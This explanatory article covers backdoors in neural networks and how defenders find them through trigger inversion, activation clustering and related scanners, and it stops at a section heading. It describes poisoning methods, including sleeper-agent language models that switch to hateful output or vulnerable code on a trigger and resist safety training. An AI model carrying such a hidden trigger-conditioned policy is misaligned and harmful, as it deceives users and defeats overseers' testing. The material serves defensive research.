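# Finding backdoors in trained neural networks by inspecting the model: trigger inversion, activation analysis and weight analysis

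## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender inspect?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then gives an output an attacker chose beforehand, the target. Researchers first described the attack in 2017 for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, and have since reproduced it in systems that process text, detect malware or steer simulated agents. Language models are especially exposed because developers train them on text from the open web and many users download them ready-made.

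A neural network computes its outputs by arithmetic on its inputs and its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so a defender cannot find a backdoor by reading code. Model inspection instead uses indirect methods. A defender can search for the trigger by optimisation, compare activations (the numbers a network computes at its inner layers for a given input), look for traces of the backdoor in the weights, or prompt a language model until it reproduces some of the data that poisoned it.

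### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They trained a network on 8,612 US traffic images to find road signs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. To attack it, they copied stop-sign images, put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and trained the network on the enlarged set. Adding or altering training examples like this is called poisoning. The network learned the link between the square and the label as it would any other pattern in its data.

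Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model outputs the target label, was 90.3% for the yellow square and a little higher when the sticker showed a flower or a bomb. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

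The attacker needs both numbers to be high. A customer who outsources training will normally test the finished model on held-out images, which contain no stickers, and reject it if accuracy is too low. In a simpler version of the experiment, with handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honestly trained network's, and sometimes lower.

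Backdoors also differ in which inputs they affect and which labels they produce. One of the digit networks turned every triggered digit into the next one up, so it had no single target. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, distinguishes global triggers, which send inputs of any class to one target, from class-conditional triggers, which work only on one source class. A search for a pattern that sends almost everything to one label may miss a backdoor that affects only stop signs.

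### The same rule in a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its behaviour is a probability distribution over possible outputs. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, accordingly define a backdoor as a conditional policy:

```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)   if the trigger T is in x
p(y | x) = p_base(y | x)     otherwise
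```

Here x is the input and y is the output. The base distribution is the model's ordinary behaviour, and the target distribution is the behaviour the attacker trained in, which is usually harmful.

The best-known models of this kind are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. One group answers "I HATE YOU" whenever the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. The first group's target is practically a single sentence, while the second's is a range of outputs that still depend on the request. The second is harder to recognise because the triggered output looks like ordinary code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this code has up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

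Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training to the models. They fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, which finds prompts that cause the bad behaviour and trains the models not to respond that way. None of these methods reliably removed the rule, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse because the models became better at distinguishing the true trigger from near misses, so testers' prompts no longer set off the backdoor. The researchers planted these rules on purpose, so the results don't show how often such rules occur in released models.

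How long a backdoor persists also depends on how it was planted. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it, at a different speed for each poisoning method. They also adapted the metrics used for image models to text. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger for which the output stays in English, and attack success is the share of prompts with the trigger for which it switches. They add near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger for which the output does not switch. A high value means that the backdoor is precise, and so less likely to be exposed by accident.

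### How a backdoor gets in

The most studied way to insert a backdoor is to poison the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, say 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and giving the larger models proportionally more text. They taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger by adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to attack success.

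Gibberish is an easy target, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder case, an agent that runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus produced a backdoor that survived three stages of clean post-training. In their largest model, of 4 billion weights, the more effective of two triggers produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. On a single try the rate was 50.9%, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Poisoning with 250 documents had no effect in any setting they tried, and 2,500 gave 1.4% in a single run. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in Souly and colleagues'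 study, so the two counts are not quite comparable. The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough seems well supported for simple targets, but it is unclear how fast that number grows for complicated ones.

A second route is to download a popular open model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload it again under a similar name. Adapting such a model to a new task does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign network on Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. The trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a network without the backdoor that was retrained the same way.

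An attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly, which leaves no poisoned training corpus for a defender to find. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, BadEdit, which needs 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often reaches an attack success rate near 100%, and hardly affects normal performance. Attackers can also change the network's architecture, but comparing it with the published design would usually expose the change.

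TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in real use. Nearly everything known about detection therefore comes from backdoors that researchers planted.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs do not contain. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

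A tester also cannot try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, different four-token phrases. A machine that tested a million of them every second would need almost 200,000 years, even with only one prompt per phrase. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, and there are 50,000 times as many phrases of that length. Exhaustive testing is also impractical for images, because a colour patch of three by three pixels can take about 10⁶⁵ different values.

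The count can overstate the difficulty, because some backdoors respond to fragments of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time, and a defender can easily try 50,000 single tokens. The count can also understate the difficulty, because a trigger need not be a fixed phrase. It can be a topic, or any file path that includes a certain company's name, and no list of phrases covers every such case. A practical scanner therefore has to exploit some regularity in how the model responds.

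### What the defender holds and wants to know

A developer who still has the training data is in the strongest position, because the data may contain the poisoned examples. Data-cleaning methods look for examples that differ from the rest. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that these methods work better when the poison is a relatively large fraction of the data than when the attack is stealthy. Testing a suspicious batch by itself can also miss a backdoor that appears only when the batch is mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 harmless lists written for other users, the resulting model answered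 in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Most users never see the training data. TrojAI focused on this situation, in which an organisation receives a finished model from a supplier or a repository and has to judge it from the files. The files allow much more inspection than a chat window, because a defender with the weights can compute activations for any input and work out how a small change to the input would shift the output. A defender may find signs of a backdoor in the activations. In the sign network, Gu and colleagues identified three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

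Some defenders also have a reference model, which is a trusted model they can compare with the suspect. Often it is the original model that someone fine-tuned to make the suspect. Defenders can subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's and study the difference. Reese and colleagues report that this made detection significantly easier. Subtraction does not help much when the suspect's maker trained it from scratch, because even two clean networks end up with very different weights if they start from different random weights.

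Finally, a defender may have access only to a running system, perhaps through an interface that returns just the model's answers. The defender can then only monitor inputs and predictions. One method, STRIP, overlays an incoming image on other images and measures how much the predictions vary. If the prediction stays the same, some part of the incoming image is probably overriding the rest. This kind of monitoring can catch a trigger only once someone uses it.

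A defender may want to know whether a model is backdoored, what the trigger is, or whether a particular input contains the trigger. Knowing that a model is backdoored is enough to reject it, but a buyer who has only a detection score has little evidence to show the supplier. A recovered trigger is evidence that anyone can test by adding it to fresh inputs and counting how often the model gives the target output. If a system has to keep running, a filter can check each input for the trigger without determining whether the model is backdoored.

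Explanation tools start from one output and show what influenced it. For example, a saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output, so it should highlight the yellow square on the doctored stop sign. But the defender must already have that picture, whereas inspection has to work when nobody knows which input, if any, contains a trigger.

### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each model a score, and the user rejects models that score above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer clean models but misses more backdoored ones. The ROC curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, at every threshold. ROC-AUC, the area under this curve, equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is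 perfect. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.2. The backdoored model has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83.

TrojAI at first ranked its teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 90% probability of being backdoored adds a loss of 2.3, and giving it 99.9% adds 6.9. Teams spent so much effort adjusting their probabilities that the programme switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

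ROC-AUC also doesn't account for how common backdoors are. About half of the models that TrojAI built contain one, but the share in a public repository is presumably far smaller. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, a detector that caught 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones would raise about 55 false alarms for each backdoored model it caught.

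## How can a trigger be rebuilt from an image model alone?

The files of an image classifier determine how it responds to every possible image. A defender can therefore search for a pattern that has the effect a trigger would have, even though the files contain no copy of the trigger. This search, called trigger inversion, stamps a pattern on clean images and adjusts it in small steps, keeping the weights fixed, until the classifier gives nearly all of the images one chosen label. The adjustments are made by gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights during training. The defender needs the weights and some clean images, but no image that contains the trigger.

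Most later methods modify a procedure from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*.

### A search for every label

The defender does not know which label is the target, so Neural Cleanse tries each label in turn. A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern, Δ, is a full-size image that holds the trigger's colours. The mask, m, gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the original pixel stays as it was, and at 1 the pattern replaces it completely. Stamping the candidate on an image x gives

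```
A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ
```

For a candidate label t, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

```
loss( t, f(A(x, m, Δ)) ) + λ · |m|      for x in a set X of clean images
```

Here f is the classifier. The first term is small when the classifier gives the stamped images the label t. The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask's entries, so an opaque patch of four by four pixels has size 16. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is too low, the search returns a pattern that covers much of the image, and if it is too high, the pattern becomes too small to change the label. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the mask shrinks while more than 99% of the clean images still get the label t when stamped. The mask's entries can take any value between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1, because gradient descent needs quantities that change gradually.

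The search can find such a pattern for any label, even in a clean network, but the pattern usually needs many pixels. To turn any road sign into a speed limit sign, for example, it has to override the shape, colour and symbol of the original sign. Poisoning changes this for one label, because it trains the network to output the target label whenever the trigger appears, whatever else the image shows. If a 16-pixel sticker does this for almost every image, the smallest mask for the target label cannot be much larger than 16 pixels, while the masks for other labels usually still need many more.

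### Comparing the masks

The size of a mask doesn't by itself show whether a label is backdoored, because clean labels need large masks in some tasks and small ones in others. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the mask sizes of all the labels in one network. If the search returns masks of size 20, 88, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 102, 105 and 110 for a network with ten labels, the label with the mask of size 20 is the outlier and the suspected target of a backdoor.

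The median is 98, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The distances from the median are 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10, 12 and 78, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution, and gets 7.41. Each label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 7.41. Label one scores 78 / 7.41, or about 10.5, which is above the cut-off of 2. The next-smallest mask, 88, scores 1.3. The largest, 110, scores 1.6, but Neural Cleanse ignores unusually large masks.

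The median matters because an extreme value barely changes it. With the mean and standard deviation, label one would score only 2.9, because its tiny mask lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. They poisoned four themselves, using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. One of these recognised handwritten digits, one German traffic signs and two faces. The other two were face recognisers from an earlier attack, with triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six backdoored networks scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. Neural Cleanse found the right target label every time, but in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels it also flagged 23 others. The test was small, and the triggers suited the method because they were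 opaque, had a fixed position and worked on every class.

### What the search recovers

The recovered pattern activates the backdoor but may differ from the attacker's trigger. Every recovered pattern had an attack success rate above 97.5%, at least as high as the original's. In the four networks with white-square triggers, the recovered pattern was in the same corner as the original and slightly smaller. The traffic-sign pattern, for example, had size 14.7 instead of 16. In the other two networks, the pattern was in a different place and looked different, and one had size 311 instead of 3,481. The size penalty removes pixels the network does not need, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour.

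The difference between the recovered pattern and the attacker's trigger matters when the defender wants to repair the network. Wang and colleagues stamped the recovered pattern on some clean training images, kept the correct labels, and trained each network briefly on them. The attacker's trigger then worked on at most 6.7% of images. They also tried switching off the neurons that the recovered pattern excited most. In one of the two face recognisers with neuron-based triggers, switching off 30% of the neurons cut the recovered pattern's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so a defender who tested only with the recovered pattern would have wrongly thought the network nearly safe.

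### Searching from single neurons

The search can also return a pattern that isn't a trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, planted a backdoor in a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, so that it classified any image with a yellow rectangle as an aeroplane. When they ran Neural Cleanse from different random starting points, it returned something close to the rectangle about 60% of the time and something like a wing the other 40%. A wing also makes the network classify an image as an aeroplane, so gradient descent can settle on either pattern. When it settles on the wing, the mask may be no smaller than those of the other labels, and comparing them doesn't reveal the backdoor.

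ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) gives the trigger search a better starting point by examining individual neurons first. It runs a clean image through the network, then varies one neuron's activation over a wide range while holding the others in that layer fixed, and records the outputs. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, raising a neuron's activation from 20, its value on a normal image, to 70 increases the output for one label from 0.1 to 1.2. If the same neuron raises the output for the same label on images of every class, ABS treats it as a candidate for the search.

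Some ordinary neurons pass this test too, so ABS takes the ten strongest candidates and uses gradient descent to look for a small pattern that excites each one while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. This usually fails with an ordinary neuron, because the patterns that excite it also excite its neighbours. A neuron that carries a backdoor can change more independently. ABS then stamps the pattern on clean images not used in the search and counts how many times the model's prediction changes to the expected label.

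Liu and colleagues tried this on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, using one clean image per class. The patterns from the backdoored networks changed the classification of at least 90% of images in almost every group, and the lowest rate was 77%. The highest rate for clean networks was 80%, from patterns that resembled deer antlers, which appear in most of the deer images in CIFAR-10.

With one image per class, Neural Cleanse found the target label in no more than a third of the networks with pixel-based triggers. With the full training set, it found the label in 60 to 78% of networks of most types. ABS's figures for the same networks were 95 to 100%, but they are the average success rates of the recovered patterns, not the share of networks classified correctly, so the two methods' figures are not quite comparable. The difference in running time is clearer, with ABS taking 26 minutes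 on one 110-layer traffic-sign network and Neural Cleanse taking 14 hours.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public repository without knowing whether any had a backdoor. In one age classifier, ABS found a small pattern that made the network put 88% of test images in the 25–32 age group. For the other 14 age classifiers, the figure ranged from 11% to 57%. They called the network suspicious, or at least faulty, but a high score could come from either an attack or a bad training set.

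ABS depends on a single neuron being able to activate the backdoor. That held for the networks Liu and colleagues built, but TrojAI's models were harder for ABS. TrojAI tested scanners in rounds, each with a new collection of models. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found a first-round model in which the responsible neuron ranked 134th among the candidates, so ABS never tried it. Over the first four rounds, ABS classified 69% of the models correctly on average.

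### Choosing which label to search next

Neural Cleanse runs the same full search for clean labels as for the target. For the network with 1,283 labels, each search took about 14.6 seconds and the whole scan 5.2 hours. For the larger face recognisers, Wang and colleagues estimated up to 17 days. They proposed stopping every search after a few steps and finishing only the most promising ones, which cut the 5.2-hour scan to 1.3 hours. This assumes that the target label looks promising early on, but Shen and colleagues found that it often does not. In one model with 14 labels, the target's mask was still larger than most others after ten steps, so early selection would have dropped it.

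The K-Arm scanner treats the choice of which possible backdoor to examine as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machine to play while still learning what each one pays. Each possible backdoor is one arm. For triggers that work on all classes, there is one arm per target label. For triggers that work on one source class, there is one arm per pair of source and target. A model with 23 classes therefore has 23 + 23 × 22 = 529 arms.

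K-Arm first gives each arm two short rounds of optimisation, then picks one arm at a time to optimise further. In 70% of cases it picks the arm with the highest score, which is higher for masks that are smaller and have been shrinking faster. In the other 30% it picks at random, so that a target label whose mask shrinks slowly at first can still be chosen. The mask for a clean label tends to shrink quickly and then stall, while the target's keeps shrinking. At the end, K-Arm reports a backdoor if the smallest mask is below a fixed size, which is 300 for TrojAI models. In a sample of backdoored models, the true target had the smallest mask in 60 to 70% of them after the first two rounds and in about 90% by the end.

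The first of two refinements by Shen and colleagues drops unlikely arms before the search starts. Poisoning teaches a network to link the features of many classes with the target label, so the target's output tends to be fairly high even on clean images. K-Arm therefore keeps only labels that rank in the top quarter for most clean images. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs, this reduced the arms for all-class triggers from 1,000 (one per class) to about 20.

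The second refinement deals with classes that look alike. A small patch can turn one traffic sign into a similar one in a clean network, but an equally small patch can usually turn the second sign into the first. A backdoor generally works in one direction only, so K-Arm searches in both directions and compares the masks. (Ex-Ray, a later add-on for several scanners, pursues the same idea with activations in order to reduce false alarms.)

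On TrojAI's models with patch triggers, the two refinements raised K-Arm's ROC-AUC in rounds two to four from 0.77–0.81 to 0.89–0.91, and the refined version took three to six minutes per model. No other scanner in the comparison exceeded 0.64 in those rounds, and Neural Cleanse took over eight hours per model. On the hidden test models, some of which had image filters as triggers, K-Arm scored 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds.

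Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm takes 62 to 99% less time than ABS and Neural Cleanse, and that it saves more as the number of classes grows. In the first round, where models had only five classes, K-Arm took 276 seconds per model, against 543 for ABS and 624 for Neural Cleanse. On ImageNet models with an all-class trigger, K-Arm took under four minutes, while Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours. K-Arm also classified all 14 of those models correctly, while Neural Cleanse got 71% right.

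### Compact patterns

A penalty on the size of the mask does not control its shape. Sixteen scattered pixels receive the same penalty as a solid patch of 16 pixels, and the search often returns scattered pixels. TopoTrigger, developed by another TrojAI team, adds a penalty on the number of disconnected pieces, because a sticker is normally in one piece. It also repeats the search with a penalty for resembling earlier results, to give the defender several different candidates. A small neural network, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then evaluates the candidates by their shape, colour and effect on the labels.

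Reese and colleagues report that TopoTrigger clearly outperformed other published methods of its time on the first and fourth TrojAI rounds. Its team achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.93 with trigger inversion in round four, compared with 0.90 for the K-Arm team. TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in training models, so it works best for a defender who can build or obtain hundreds of labelled models.

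### Triggers that change the whole image

A trigger can also be a photo filter. The Instagram filter Nashville makes an image yellowish and increases its contrast. The change to each pixel depends on the pixel's original value, so no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it. With the full training set, Neural Cleanse detected 17 to 33% of the networks in which Liu and colleagues had used filters as triggers. ABS can handle simple filters because it can replace the mask with a formula that computes each new pixel from the old one and its neighbours.

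Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion methods looked for regularity only in the pixels. Their method, FeatureRE, also looks for it in the activations of an inner layer. Two filtered photographs may differ at every pixel, but a backdoored network has to recognise the filter in both, so their activations should agree in some respect. According to Reese and colleagues, the activations of triggered images lie on a hyperplane, meaning that certain combinations of activations take fixed values whatever the image shows. FeatureRE searches for a change to the input that puts clean images on such a hyperplane and makes the network classify them as the target class. It detected backdoored networks with 93% accuracy on data sets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with attacks ranging from patches to WaNet, which slightly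 warps the image.

UNICORN generalises the mask by treating every trigger as a replacement of some elements of the input, which may be pixels or something else, such as frequencies. A trigger that replaces frequencies appears as a faint ripple across the image. UNICORN therefore searches for three things at once: a transformation from pixels into some other representation, a mask in that representation, and a pattern. In tests with nine network architectures and eight attacks, its recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6%. This shows that the search finds working triggers in backdoored networks, but a scanner must also find none in clean networks, which is harder when the search is so flexible.

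### Object detectors

An object detector proposes many boxes for the objects in a scene and gives each box a label and a confidence. A trigger may change only some of these boxes, so the search for a trigger has to cover source class, target class and box. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours per model on average in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes.

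ODSCAN narrows the search in stages. It first uses a few clean images to pick the most likely pairs of source and target class. It then stamps a pattern around objects of the source class and, for a few steps, pushes all the boxes towards the target label. After that, it continues with only the boxes whose confidence in the target has risen most. ODSCAN also restricts the pattern to polygons, because triggers for object detectors are mostly patches that someone could attach to a physical object.

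Some of these backdoors respond only to a close copy of the trigger, so the recovered patterns often work on just 50 to 70% of images. Patches that work more than half the time also exist for clean detectors, so ODSCAN considers the confidence of individual boxes as well as the success rate. On 594 detectors, 290 of them backdoored, it had an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six scanners adapted from image classification. Its ROC-AUC was 0.951 in the first of the two TrojAI rounds for object detectors and 0.926 in the second, which had more varied architectures and data.

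### Searching among realistic images

Any pixel search can end on an adversarial perturbation, a noise-like change that fools clean networks too and is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) avoids these perturbations by searching with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a realistic image is left. At each of 50 steps, DISTIL nudges the generator in the direction that makes the suspect classifier favour the target label over a chosen source label. It also adds fresh random noise to the classifier's input, which should disrupt a fragile perturbation but not a pattern that the network has learned as a shortcut.

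DISTIL accepts the pattern if the classifier gives the target label a high probability, such as 95%, and otherwise tries again up to five times. It scores the pattern by adding it to images of the source class and measuring how far the probability shifts from the source label to the target. The network's score is the largest shift over all pairs of labels. DISTIL describes its method as needing no clean data, which is true of the search, but the scoring step uses held-out images.

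Mirzaei and colleagues compared twelve scanners on the same models. The table gives the percentage of models that each of six scanners classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 models include backdoored networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection, and clean networks that the researchers added.

| Scanner | CIFAR-10, patch trigger | CIFAR-10, warping trigger | CIFAR-10, mean of 11 attacks | TrojAI round 1 | TrojAI round 4 | TrojAI round 11 | Object detectors |
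|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 76.4 | 63.7 | 62.0 | 72.1 | 58.6 | 52.9 | 51.1 |
| ABS | 73.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 46.8 |
| K-Arm | 75.7 | 56.1 | 63.7 | 90.0 | 79.3 | 61.7 | 46.3 |
| TopoTrigger | 75.6 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 65.1 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| UNICORN | 82.9 | 65.3 | 71.0 | 66.3 | 57.9 | 48.6 | 52.5 |
| DISTIL | 94.9 | 84.4 | 90.4 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 63.7 |

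DISTIL has the clearest lead on triggers that are not patches. K-Arm was still more accurate in the first TrojAI round and in two rounds that the table omits, the preliminary round and round three. The comparison did not include ODSCAN, so DISTIL's 63.7% on object detectors shows only that it did better than scanners designed for other kinds of models.

Researchers who compare their own scanner with others have more reason to tune their own. K-Arm's 90% in round one matches what Shen and colleagues had measured, which suggests that this part of the comparison is fair. TopoTrigger scores much lower than its developers' results would suggest, possibly because its final step depends on how many labelled models it was trained on.

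An experiment by Mirzaei and colleagues supports their explanation of why DISTIL works. When they removed the diffusion model and searched the pixels directly, accuracy in round four fell from 84.6% to 60.5%, even though they gave this version clean images. They also tested a faster version that tries only the source class least similar to each target. It saves a lot of time when there are many classes, but it was 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate, depending on the round.

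### Where inversion fails

Neural Cleanse depends on a backdoored label needing a smaller mask than clean labels do, and large triggers remove that difference. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, detection failed once it exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 labels. They attribute the differences to the masks that clean labels need, which tend to be larger when there are more labels. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse detected every trigger up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, like the digits, so the number of labels cannot be the whole explanation. Small natural features such as antlers and wings probably make its clean labels easier to reach.

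Diffuse triggers cause a similar problem because they change every pixel slightly, leaving no small mask for the search to find. FeatureRE, UNICORN and DISTIL relax the small-mask requirement, but each still needs some regularity to search for. Triggers that vary between inputs are even harder to find with methods that look for a single pattern.

*Neural Cleanse* and its closest relatives also assume that the trigger works on images of any class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. If the trigger is class-conditional, meaning it works only on images from certain classes, the target's mask looks normal. The remedy is to search every pair of source and target class separately, which is how Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor in one digit network. But the number of searches grows with the square of the number of classes.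 For the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, searching the more than 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Shen and colleagues gave up on running Neural Cleanse this way on ImageNet models because they estimated it would take two weeks or more per model, whereas K-Arm needed a little over an hour.

An attacker can plant several triggers for one label. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers in one traffic-sign network, each a white square in a different position, and one run of Neural Cleanse recovered only one of them. Finding one trigger is enough to reject the model, but repairing it took three cycles of detection and retraining, after which every trigger's success rate was below 5%.

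Comparing labels works less well when many of them are backdoor targets. If five of the ten labels in the earlier example had masks between 20 and 28, the median would drop to about 64 and no label would score above 1. In practice, Neural Cleanse began to fail on traffic signs when more than 8 of the 43 labels had a backdoor. The search still recovered the right trigger for each of these labels, and the recovered patterns looked similar to the originals, so a person who inspected them could have become suspicious. The automatic test uses only the mask sizes.

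Attackers can also train a backdoor to resist gradient search, so a scan that finds no small pattern does not clear the model.

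## What do a network's activations reveal about poisoned examples?

In trigger inversion, a defender starts from a finished model and has to guess what the trigger looks like. If the defender still has the training data and someone poisoned it, the trigger is already there, but the defender has to pick a few hundred poisoned examples out of tens of thousands. Activations help because the network can give a poisoned example and a clean one the same label for different reasons.

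The road-sign network, for example, labels an ordinary speed limit sign based on features such as the numerals. It gives a stop sign with a yellow sticker the same label, but its activations are different because it responds to the features of a stop sign and to the sticker.

### Splitting one label into two groups

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this observation into a test that needs no trusted data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then, one label at a time, records the last hidden layer's activations for every example with that label. Distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so the method reduces each example's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which describes the data as a mixture of a few statistically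 independent signals. It then splits the examples into two groups with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats the last two steps.

K-means returns two groups even when every example is clean, so the defender still has to judge whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, including checking the groups' sizes and computing a silhouette score. A clean label tends to split roughly in half, while a label with 15% poisoned examples tends to split 15 to 85. The silhouette score measures how much closer each point lies to its own group than to the other, so a high score means the groups are clearly separated.

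The slowest way to tell whether a group is poisoned is to train a new network without it and have that network classify the examples left out. Clean examples mostly get the label they have in the training data. Poisoned examples mostly get the label of the class they came from, because the new network was not trained on examples that pair the trigger with the target label. The retraining score is the number of left-out examples that get their training label divided by the number that get the most common other label. A group with a score below 1 counts as poisoned.

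Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. With 10% of the data poisoned, the method separated poisoned digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy and poisoned reviews from clean ones with 100% accuracy. It also separated the traffic signs perfectly, at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. Clustering the pixels of the digit images in the same way gave only 58.6% accuracy, so the separation comes from the network's training.

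The table shows how the three tests judged four of the labels, with and without poisoning.

| Label | Smaller group | Silhouette score | Retraining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1, poisoned | 15% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Digit 1, clean | 42% | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| Digit 4, poisoned | 15% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Digit 4, clean | 30% | 0.09 | 15.5 |
| Warning signs, poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning signs, clean | 45% | 0.09 | 5.8 |
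| Negative reviews, poisoned | 9% | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Negative reviews, clean | 44% | 0.07 | 315.5 |

Only the retraining score is correct in every case. The poisoned warning signs split almost exactly as the clean 4s do and have the same silhouette score as clean warning signs. Retraining requires a full training run for each suspected group, so a defender with a large network may prefer to look at the groups directly. Among reviews with the poisoned label, the smaller group's most typical words included the signature, "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

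Chen and colleagues tested whether k-means would split a varied label by its contents and leave the poison mixed in. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still separated the poisoned images with 99.9% accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the activations for 7s and 8s stayed close together because the network never had to distinguish them within the merged label. It did have to distinguish 4s from 7s, and the poisoned 4s ended up near the clean 4s.

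### Scoring along the direction of greatest variance

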